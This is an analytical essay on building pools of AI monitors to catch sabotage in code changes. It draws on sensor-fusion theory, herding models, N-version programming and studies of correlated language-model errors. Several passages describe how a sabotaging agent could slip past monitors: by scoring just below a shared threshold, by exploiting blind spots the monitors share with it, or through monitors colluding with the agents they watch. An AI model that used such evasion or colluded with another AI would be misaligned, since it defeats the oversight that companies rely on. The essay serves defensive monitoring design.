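Sanjari and colleagues prove that a common rule optimal for infinitely many sensors is also nearly optimal for a large finite team, as measured by the error exponent. They don't say how large the team must be. Tsitsiklis, in his survey, reports computations in which a common rule did very well with only about ten sensors.

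The exponent is a coarse measure. A company with a thousand identical monitors could replace five of them with a different kind and hardly change the exponent. So the theorem gives a reason to spend a large budget on one kind of monitor, but little reason to discard a few of another kind that the company already has.

### More threats to tell apart

With more than two hypotheses, identical rules can fail however many monitors there are. Suppose a change may be harmless, leak data or switch off logging, and each monitor can answer only one yes-or-no question about it. If every monitor reports whether the change looks like a leak, the company can't tell a harmless change from one that switches off logging.

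In Tsitsiklis's version of this example, a third of the sensors should look for each of the three possibilities, so two thirds of them help distinguish any given pair.

M hypotheses form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and a large team's errors come mostly from the pair it finds hardest to tell apart. Tsitsiklis proves that the team never needs more different rules than there are pairs, which means at most one rule for two hypotheses, three for three and 45 for ten. It may need far fewer if one rule works well for many pairs.

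A company that only has to decide whether to block a change needs less variety, because it must tell harmless changes from each kind of attack but doesn't have to tell the attacks from each other. By the same argument, ten kinds of attack then require at most ten rules, compared with at most 55 for telling all eleven possibilities apart. In the example with leaks and logging, every monitor could report whether the change looks harmless. Variety becomes useful when the company must respond differently to different attacks, for instance by changing passwords after a leak, or when no single question exposes every kind of attack.

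Because the hardest pair determines the exponent, the result also gives some protection against an attacker who chooses the kind of attack, but only among the kinds the company thought to include.

### Many verdicts or a few detailed reports

Suppose each monitor gives a change a suspicion score that averages +1 for harmful changes and −1 for harmless ones, with random errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1. Half of the changes are harmful. A monitor that reports only whether its score is positive is right 84 percent of the time. Ten monitors then do as follows:

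| What the company receives | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Ten verdicts | 0.7% |
| Ten scores | 0.08% |
| Two scores, from two of the monitors | 7.9% |

Scores are clearly better than verdicts when the number of monitors is fixed. A verdict carries only about 63 percent of the information in a score, so it takes around sixteen verdicts to match ten scores. A scale with just four levels, such as "clearly fine", "probably fine", "probably harmful" and "clearly harmful", avoids much of this loss, keeping about 88 percent of the information. Chamberland and Veeravalli note that in most detection problems, the first few bits of a message contain nearly all the useful information.

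The comparison changes if the monitors share a channel that can carry only a fixed number of bits. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003) study sensors with this limit in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*. They prove that if one bit can carry at least half of the information in a full observation, the best team has as many sensors as there are bits, and each sends one bit. This is because a sensor that sends two or more bits uses at least twice as much of the channel but provides at most twice the information. The scores above meet the condition that one bit can carry half of the information. If the channel can carry ten bits, ten verdicts lead to a wrong decision 0.7 percent of the time, while two five-bit scores do so at least 7.9 percent of the time.

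Jayaweera's *Large System Decentralized Detection Performance Under Communication Constraints* reaches a similar conclusion for sensors that share transmission power and bandwidth. Many rough reports do better than one or a few very good ones, even when the signals interfere with each other. Giving one sensor all the power makes its message clearer but can't remove the errors in what that sensor observed.

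These results favour using many sensors that send short messages. They don't show that weak sensors are better, because every sensor in these models observes equally well. The models also limit only communication. For AI monitors, sending a score instead of a verdict takes almost no compute compared with reading the code. A communication limit matters more when a person makes the final decision and has time to read either ten verdicts or two detailed reports.

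#### When equal shares are best

A company may have fewer monitors than the channel has bits. In *Optimality of Rate Balancing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Tarighati and Jaldén (2015) look for conditions under which sensors should share the bits as equally as possible, so that no two sensors' shares differ by more than one bit. They prove that this is best for one common model of noise, as judged by a measure closely related to Chernoff information, and conjecture that it is also best for bell-curve noise. In *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Tarighati and Jaldén (2015) compare ways for six sensors to share 12 bits. Giving each sensor two bits led to fewer errors than any unequal division they tried.

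Giving each sensor an equal share of the bits works because of diminishing returns. If each extra bit adds less information than the one before, moving a bit from a sensor with many to one with few increases the total information.

Middling code reviews do badly for the same reason. The first cent spent on a review provides 0.14 units of information, the second adds 0.10, and the third and fourth add about 0.21 each. Because returns rise after the second cent, a company does better to concentrate its money on strong reviews than to spread it over middling ones. If a new model made middling reviews much better at the same price, returns would diminish and reviews of equal strength could become the better choice.

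### What the theorems assume

The most important assumption is independence. Tsitsiklis explains that without it, the best rule for a sensor may no longer be a simple threshold, and that finding the best rules is NP-hard even for two sensors. Monitors built on the same model are likely to violate this assumption.

The theorems also assume that nobody adapts to the sensors, so the probability that a harmful change looks clean, odd or alarming stays the same whatever rules the monitors use. An attacker who knows that every monitor has the same threshold can write sabotage that tends to score just below it. Adding more monitors with that threshold would help little, although sharing scores could still reveal that every monitor rated the sabotage as slightly suspicious.

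The centre's decision rule, like vote weights, depends on measured error rates, which may not hold for kinds of attack the company has never seen.

### Monitors who see earlier verdicts

So far, the monitors have reported separately. If they work in sequence and can read earlier verdicts, they may start to copy each other. Abhijit Banerjee described this effect, known as herding, in 1992, and so did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In their models, people who reason correctly can all end up copying a mistake.

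Suppose each monitor's own evidence supports the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, and harmful and harmless changes are equally common. Each monitor sees all earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and gives the verdict that is more likely to be right.

The first monitor follows its evidence. If the second monitor's evidence points the other way, it cancels out the first verdict, and the second monitor tosses a coin. Suppose that both have said "harmless" and the third has evidence of harm. Two verdicts outweigh one piece of evidence, so the third also says "harmless". It would have said the same with evidence that the change was harmless, so the fourth monitor learns nothing from its verdict. The fourth and all later monitors are therefore in the same position as the third.

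After only two monitors, such a herd has formed 79 percent of the time. If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next two. An endless line of monitors settles on the right answer about 75 percent of the time:

(0.7² + 0.21/2) / (0.7² + 0.3² + 0.21) = 0.595/0.79 ≈ 0.753.

Three monitors that vote independently reach the right verdict 78 percent of the time, and eleven do so 92 percent of the time. The endless line of monitors is right less often than the group of three because it uses so little of its members' evidence.

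The result depends on how the monitors break ties. If each monitor follows its own evidence when the arguments are balanced, its verdict reveals more of that evidence, and the line is right 84 percent of the time, about as often as five independent votes. A company can give its monitors this instruction at no cost, though having them judge separately is even better.

#### Where to put the strong monitor

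Suppose one monitor is right 90 percent of the time and many others are each right 70 percent of the time. If the strong monitor goes first, all the rest copy it. The company then sees many identical verdicts, which together are no better evidence than the strong monitor's verdict alone.

If the strong monitor goes last, the others form a herd before it gives its verdict, but its own evidence is strong enough to overrule them, and it is still right 90 percent of the time. This order is better because the company can again use agreement to judge how far to trust the strong monitor. With the better way of breaking ties, the strong monitor is right 98 percent of the time when it agrees with the herd and 62 percent of the time when it doesn't.

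Putting the better monitor last isn't always best, however. Tsitsiklis's survey describes a chain of two sensors in which only the first one's message reaches the second, which then decides. The best order can depend on how likely each hypothesis is beforehand, as shown by a counterexample to the conjecture that the better sensor should always decide.

#### Chains that never become reliable

In a longer chain, each sensor may see only the verdict just before its own. Tsitsiklis compares this arrangement with one where all sensors report to one centre. With two hypotheses and one-bit messages, if there is a limit to how strong any single piece of evidence can be, the chain's error never falls below some positive level, however long the chain is. When sensors report to a centre, the error falls exponentially as more are added.

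If evidence can be arbitrarily strong, a long enough chain can become reliable, but usually much more slowly. Tay (2007) proves that the miss rate also falls more slowly than exponentially when each sensor's rule is chosen only to make its own verdict accurate. With two sensors, however, a chain is at least as good as two separate one-bit reports, because the second sensor can use all of its own evidence.

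In the herding example, one observation multiplies the odds by at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so it can't outweigh two agreeing verdicts. A code reviewer sometimes finds much stronger evidence, such as the exact line that sends passwords to an unknown server. Evidence like this can end a herd if the monitor still looks for it after reading that everyone else approved the change.

#### Passing on the evidence

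Herding stops if monitors pass on their evidence instead of only their verdicts. The eleventh monitor in line then has eleven pieces of evidence and is right 92 percent of the time, the same as a majority vote of eleven independent monitors.

*Cooperative Hypothesis Testing by Two Observers with Asymmetric Information* (Raghavan and Baras, 2020) compares several ways for two observers to reach a joint decision. The observers can send all their observations to a coordinator, exchange one-bit verdicts until they agree, or exchange verdicts along with information about how accurate those verdicts are. A verdict usually leaves out some of the evidence behind it, but if the observers' evidence is independent and each has enough of it, they are no more likely to agree on a wrong answer than the coordinator is to make an error.

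Agreement between monitors is reliable partly because they often disagree at first. Two monitors with the suspicion scores described earlier both give the wrong verdict only 2.5 percent of the time, while a company that added their scores would be wrong 7.9 percent of the time. But the monitors disagree in 27 percent of cases, which someone has to settle. Exchanging verdicts is therefore a reasonable way to identify changes that need more work, though it would be wasteful to decide every change that way.

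### Language models that read each other's answers

Language models may follow others even when the evidence doesn't justify it, unlike the people in the herding models. Weng, Chen and Wang tested this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) by showing models other agents' answers to reasoning problems. The models tended to conform, even to wrong answers, and the degree of conformity depended on the size of the majority and how long the agents had interacted. Asking a model to reflect on its answer reduced conformity.

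*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that an agent's tendency to conform depends on how confident it is in its own answer compared with how confident its peers seem, and on how the peers' answers are presented. In a pool of unequal monitors, a strong model may therefore give up a correct verdict if a weak model sounds more certain.

A monitor that conforms in this way can ignore even conclusive evidence, so a herd of language models may be harder to break than the theory suggests. The simplest protection is to have each monitor record its score and reasons before it sees those of the others. The company can then let the monitors discuss the change and compare their final scores with the recorded ones. If a monitor revises its score without citing new evidence, the company can count the original.

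## When monitors make the same mistakes

Monitors can differ in how many attacks they miss and in which attacks they miss. The comparisons of mixed and uniform pools so far have varied the number of misses and mostly assumed that monitors make errors independently. But two monitors may miss the same attacks even if neither sees the other's verdict, because the same code fools them both. The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches, which its overall catch rate doesn't show.

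### What overlap costs

Suppose two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same attacks. Both miss an attack with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the independent case, and the second is what overlap adds. For two pairs with the same average miss rate, this gives:

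| Both monitors miss the attack | Miss rates 30% and 30% | Miss rates 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 17.8% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 30.0% | 20.0% |

A correlation of 0.5 lowers either pair's catch rate by about ten percentage points, while making the monitors unequal raises it by less than two. Lowering the equal pair's correlation from 0.5 to 0.42 would help as much as making the monitors unequal. At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor in the equal pair catches 70 percent of all attacks but only 35 percent of those the first one misses.

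In the last row, the stronger monitor misses only attacks that the weaker one also misses, so the pair is exactly as good as the stronger monitor alone. Strength matters a great deal in this case, but the company could save money by buying only the strong monitor. With this much overlap, the code-review pool of one strong and two weak reviewers would catch 90 percent of harmful changes, and the three middling reviewers would catch 60 percent. Six weak reviews would catch 45 percent, compared with 97.2 percent if their errors were independent.

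Overlap between false alarms helps under the "any alarm" rule. If three reviewers each have a false alarm rate of 5 percent and always flag the same harmless changes, the pool flags 5 percent of harmless changes, compared with 14.3 percent if their false alarms were independent.

### Hard cases and different methods

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee this, though many engineers had expected it to.

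Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will almost always fail together more often than if they were independent.

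Two monitors can often miss the same attacks even if their errors on any particular attack are independent. Suppose a quarter of attacks are hard, and each monitor misses 90 percent of the hard ones and 10 percent of the rest. Each monitor then misses 30 percent of all attacks. Both miss the same attack 21 percent of the time, instead of the 9 percent expected if all attacks were equally hard. If one monitor misses an attack, the attack was probably a hard one, so the other monitor has probably missed it too.

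Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding more versions always helps. Under majority rule, it can make the results worse. Suppose 40 percent of attacks are hard, and each monitor independently misses 60 percent of those and none of the others. One monitor misses 24 percent of all attacks, a majority of three misses 26 percent, and a very large panel misses nearly 40 percent, because almost every hard attack gets past most of its members.

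#### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. What is hard for a team using method A may be easy for a team using method B. The chance that both programs fail is then

(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

Two monitors that use different methods can miss the same attack less often than they would if their misses were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. Type A monitors miss 10 percent of the first kind and 50 percent of the second, and type B monitors do the reverse, so every monitor misses 30 percent overall. If both monitors are type A, 13 percent of attacks get past both. With one of each type, only 5 percent do, compared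 with 9 percent if misses were independent.

According to the review in *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), if one working version is enough and the methods are equally good and otherwise comparable, the best plan is to use every available method as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC.

They add that a different method can be too weak to be worth using. Suppose type B monitors missed 90 percent of the first kind of attack and 40 percent of the second. Type B would still do best on the kind of attack that type A handles worst, but a pair with one monitor of each type would miss 14.5 percent of attacks, more than a pair of type A monitors would miss.

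Variety can also hurt under majority rule, even when all the monitors are equally reliable. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of attack. Monitor A always misses kinds 1 and 2, B misses 2 and 3, and C misses 1 and 3. Two of the three monitors miss each of these kinds, so a majority vote misses 30 percent of attacks, while three copies of A would miss only 20 percent. If one alarm is enough, the mixed pool misses no attacks, while the copies still miss 20 percent. A company that pays for variety should therefore choose a rule under which one well-founded alarm is enough.

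### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more.

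Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

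Voting still helped. In a later comparison, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 700 per million cases for a single program and 40 per million for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once per million cases. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, despite the lower average, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

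#### The dispute

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a small problem, a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance appeared in identical form in two versions.

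Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, and the Los Angeles team had not published the figures needed to check for this. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA-led experiment that used 20 programs and a process close to the one their critics recommended. One of the critics took part in that experiment, and its results were also inconsistent with independence.

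The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether the failures were independent. Neither side had tested whether a better process would reduce the overlap, though Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would make little difference.

#### The experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 test cases. On the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

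A majority vote of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a cut of about two thirds, compared with about 94 percent for the students' programs. Even so, 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity explained the students' shared faults.

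Using different programming languages made almost no difference. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) counts the joint failures within each language and finds 426 in Pascal and 424 each in Python and Rust. There were only 429 such cases in total, so at least 416 of them made two or more programs fail in every language.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. A company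 that wants its monitors to have different weaknesses should therefore start by using different models, since rewording the instructions to one model is likely to achieve less.

### Language models that answer the same questions

A monitor's job is closer to answering a question about something it has been shown than to writing code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public rankings, one of 349 models and the other of 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first ranking and 60 percent in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than that.

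Kim and colleagues found that, in the larger ranking, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, regardless of who built them. In the smaller ranking, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore provide less variety than a buyer expects.

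These agreement rates say little about monitors that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. For them, the important figure is how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes this into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

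Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Observed agreement counts both right and wrong answers, weighted by the probability each model gives them. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so having the same developer doesn't explain the trend, and harder questions explained little of it.

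#### Judges that share the mistake

Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for how accurate those models were. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, which arises because a judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. A monitor similar to the agent it watches may therefore overlook the agent's unintentional errors, but neither study tested deliberate sabotage.

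Another experiment by Goel and colleagues, which compared small and somewhat larger models on 15 language tasks, allows a rough estimate of how much a weak model adds to a strong one. The weaker models averaged 79.2 percent accuracy, and the stronger ones, after training on correct answers, averaged 86.3 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model had it would have raised accuracy to 89.2 percent, so the weaker model was right on only about a fifth of the questions that the stronger one got wrong. Both were wrong on 10.8 percent of questions, compared with about 3 percent if their errors had been independent.

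#### Panels of many models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

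9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). Some of the overlap may come from the task, since people disagreed about many of the sentences too. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes when the panel had to pick the better of two answers.

Other tests also found heavy overlap in models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

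In neither of the two panels below did a majority vote clearly beat the best member:

| | Best single model | Majority vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Fifteen models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |

The last column shows that the panels contained much more knowledge than their votes reflected. Kohli tried standard ways of weighting the judges, which closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters. The "any alarm" rule would use more of this knowledge but would also raise more false alarms.

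#### Choosing models that differ

A company can look for models that err differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a way to do this without questions that have known answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. Responses with similar patterns compress well together. They compared the result with the same responses after shuffling to remove the effects of length and character frequency.

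Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers in all ten groups of tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics and science. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure. Groups of five models chosen for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. That is a useful gain for a test that takes little effort to run, but most of the shared errors remain.

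### An attacker looks for the shared blind spot

All these figures are averages over questions that weren't chosen to defeat the models. An attacker can choose the attack, so what matters is how often all the monitors miss the one they are worst at catching. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failures, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input.

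Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. A program drawn at random fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two drawn at random both fail 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An attacker could always send the input that 70 percent of programs get wrong, and both programs would then fail 49 percent of the time. If the attacker also knew which two programs were running, it could make both fail 58 percent of the time.

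A low average correlation can even hide the worst weakness. This example compares three pairs of monitors, all of which miss 30 percent of ordinary attacks. The monitors in the first pair make independent errors on most attacks, but both always miss one rare kind that makes up 2 percent of all attacks. The other two pairs use the type A and type B monitors from the earlier example, before type B became weaker.

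| Pair | Correlation of misses | Both miss, ordinary attacks | Both miss, attacker chooses the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent except for one blind spot | 0.05 | 10% | 100% |
| Two of type A | 0.19 | 13% | 25% |
| One A and one B | −0.19 | 5% | 5% |

The first pair looks better than two monitors of type A on ordinary attacks, but it is useless against an attacker who knows the blind spot. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would not help. A weak monitor that catches half of that rare kind of attack would help more than a strong one that catches none.

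An attacker can find such a weakness without seeing the monitors' test results. If the agent runs on a model similar to the monitors', it can make a reasonable guess at what they will overlook from what it would overlook itself.

A company can look for blind spots too, but a test on random attacks may not reveal them. With 50 test attacks, there is a 36 percent chance that none belongs to the rare kind. If one does, the monitors' failure to catch it looks much like their other joint misses. The company can learn more by testing each kind of attack separately and by looking for common features among the attacks that every monitor missed.

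Kohli's panel shows that shared mistakes can follow a pattern. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where most people saw none.

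## Which premises hold for AI monitors

AI monitors can depart from the models in ways other than correlated errors. The models also assume that a budget can buy any amount of monitor strength, that extra information never hurts, and that every monitor is loyal. Most assume that attacks are random or come from one attacker who knows the odds, and many assume that a strong monitor can do anything a weak one can. Results about robots or patrols apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy can fail wherever one of these premises is false.

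### Strength as a single number

In Adler and colleagues' model, a designer can shift any amount of speed from one robot to another, but a company has to choose among the AI models on sale. It may find one monitor that catches 40 percent of attacks and another that catches 80 percent, with nothing in between. This gap matters little when each monitor reads different cases. In the two-channel example, the best permanent assignment needed a 73.3 percent monitor on the payment system. The company can get the same average catch rate by secretly sending a random five sixths of payment changes to the 80 percent monitor and the rest to the 40 percent one.

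Uneven skills are a bigger problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, describes AI systems with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. Such a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users can't tell where the holes are. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a workplace task without a hint, also found uneven skills. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 47, including 21 that Opus failed. If GPT-5.4 were simply weaker, Opus should have passed nearly all of those 47. Chance variation may explain part of the mismatch.

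Models look more alike on broader measures. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight general abilities for each of several systems and found profiles of much the same shape at different overall levels, with language among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest. Both findings can be true if models share broad strengths but fail on different individual tasks. A single score would then measure a monitor's overall strength but not identify which attacks it will miss, and an attacker who can choose the attack can exploit those misses.

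Hoeffding's inequality and the other comparisons at equal average strength still hold for each kind of attack separately, but a pool can be uniform against one kind and mixed against another. The advice to spend a large budget on copies of the best-value monitor fails if different monitors are the best value against different attacks.

#### Prices that fall at different speeds

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price falls fastest when a score has just been reached for the first time, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

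These rates would quickly change which code reviews are the best buy. Suppose the strong review needs a newly reached level of ability and the weak one a level that is two years old. The last two rows show what share of harmful changes would still escape for each cent spent on independent reviews of that kind, if one alarm is enough to block a change:

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
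| Price now | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Price in three months | 0.68 cents | 1.36 cents |
| Escapes per cent spent, now | 55% | 56% |
| Escapes per cent spent, in three months | 42% | 18% |

Strong reviews go from nearly tied to clearly ahead, until an even better model appears at a high price and the company has to redo the calculation.

The exact rate at which prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at five- to tenfold a year, and the earlier estimates it reviews range from about threefold to a thousandfold. The five tests in the full Epoch AI report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, not monitoring. A monitor's catch rate can also fall while its test scores stay the same, if the agents it watches improve. Any recommendation based on today's prices may therefore be out of date within months.

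### Extra information

One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone with the first could produce the second by adding random noise or discarding detail. David Blackwell showed this in the early 1950s. A suspicion score, for example, is at least as good as a verdict, because anyone with the score can work out the verdict. Extra evidence also can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who can ignore it. The argument also covers zero-sum games, where an extra observation only adds to a player's available strategies.

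Language models don't reliably ignore irrelevant text. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), adding an unrelated remark about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowers a model's support for "Berlin" as the completion.

Long inputs can hurt performance more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the longer documents, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most models made up answers more often. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested 26 models, with inputs of up to a million tokens. Scores averaged over lengths up to a million tokens were 24.3 percent lower than scores averaged over lengths up to 128,000. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode.

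How much a longer input lowers accuracy also depends on the task. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), lengthening the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on questions that require combining several facts, but only from 63.5 to 57 percent on questions with an answer in a single passage. A reviewer looking for sabotage spread over several files also has to combine several facts.

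#### Length or competition?

Researchers disagree about why long inputs hurt models' performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute this to length itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the relevant material word for word in 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also fell when they hid the added text from the model, leaving only a gap in its place.

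Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, replies that models never meet such gaps in training. Liu had small models find a four-digit code in a long text. Adding 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text barely lowered one model's accuracy, while hiding the same text lowered it by 46 percentage points. When similar statements filled the space instead, some giving a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

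Liu's reply is convincing for retrieval, but it doesn't settle the question for reasoning. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy on exam questions from about 59 to 36 percent. The retrieval tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. If their results carry over, near copies should distract a code reviewer more than unrelated code does, and company software often contains old versions of functions and outdated comments.

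#### Which results survive

A program that adds up weighted scores or draws random assignments uses only the relevant numbers, so Blackwell's result still applies to it. The results on weighted votes and coordination don't depend on how well a language model handles long inputs.

Passing evidence from monitor to monitor is less safe. The eleventh monitor in the herding example was right 92 percent of the time because it could use everyone's evidence. A language model in that position would have to read ten earlier reports, some of which contradict each other, and it may conform to the majority. A formula that combines eleven separate scores avoids both problems. If a monitor must read a lot, having it quote the relevant evidence before it decides may help. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4 percent in Du and colleagues' tests.

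Which of two monitors is stronger can depend on how much they have to read. In Huang and colleagues' ranking, GPT-5.2 is fourth for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and eighth for inputs up to a million. As inputs got longer, many models' scores fell less on code than on finding passages in text. But a company that tests its monitors on single code changes and then gives them whole repositories may still have ranked them wrongly.

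Reading many cases at once can also turn a good monitor into one that rarely raises an alarm. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 20,000 social media posts in one input and asked which ones showed signs of depression. Half of them did, so flagging nothing would have been 50 percent accurate. With all 20,000 posts, accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 percent, although about 95 percent of the posts GPT-5 flagged did show signs of depression. These figures imply that GPT-5 found at most about 6 percent of the posts it was looking for. It may have missed so many partly because it had to write out thousands of post numbers. If a monitor behaved this way, its alarms would be reliable, but the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence that a case was safe.

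### Loyal monitors

Team games assume that every monitor shares the defender's goal, and detection models assume that every miss is an accident. But a monitor might let an attack through on purpose. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe collusion as secret cooperation at someone else's expense. They include AI systems that share a goal their operators don't want them to have.

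Blocking communication between monitors and agents may not prevent this. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause, such as shared training, can make two systems act alike even if they exchange no messages. Some decision theorists also argue that an agent facing a near copy of itself has a reason to cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice.

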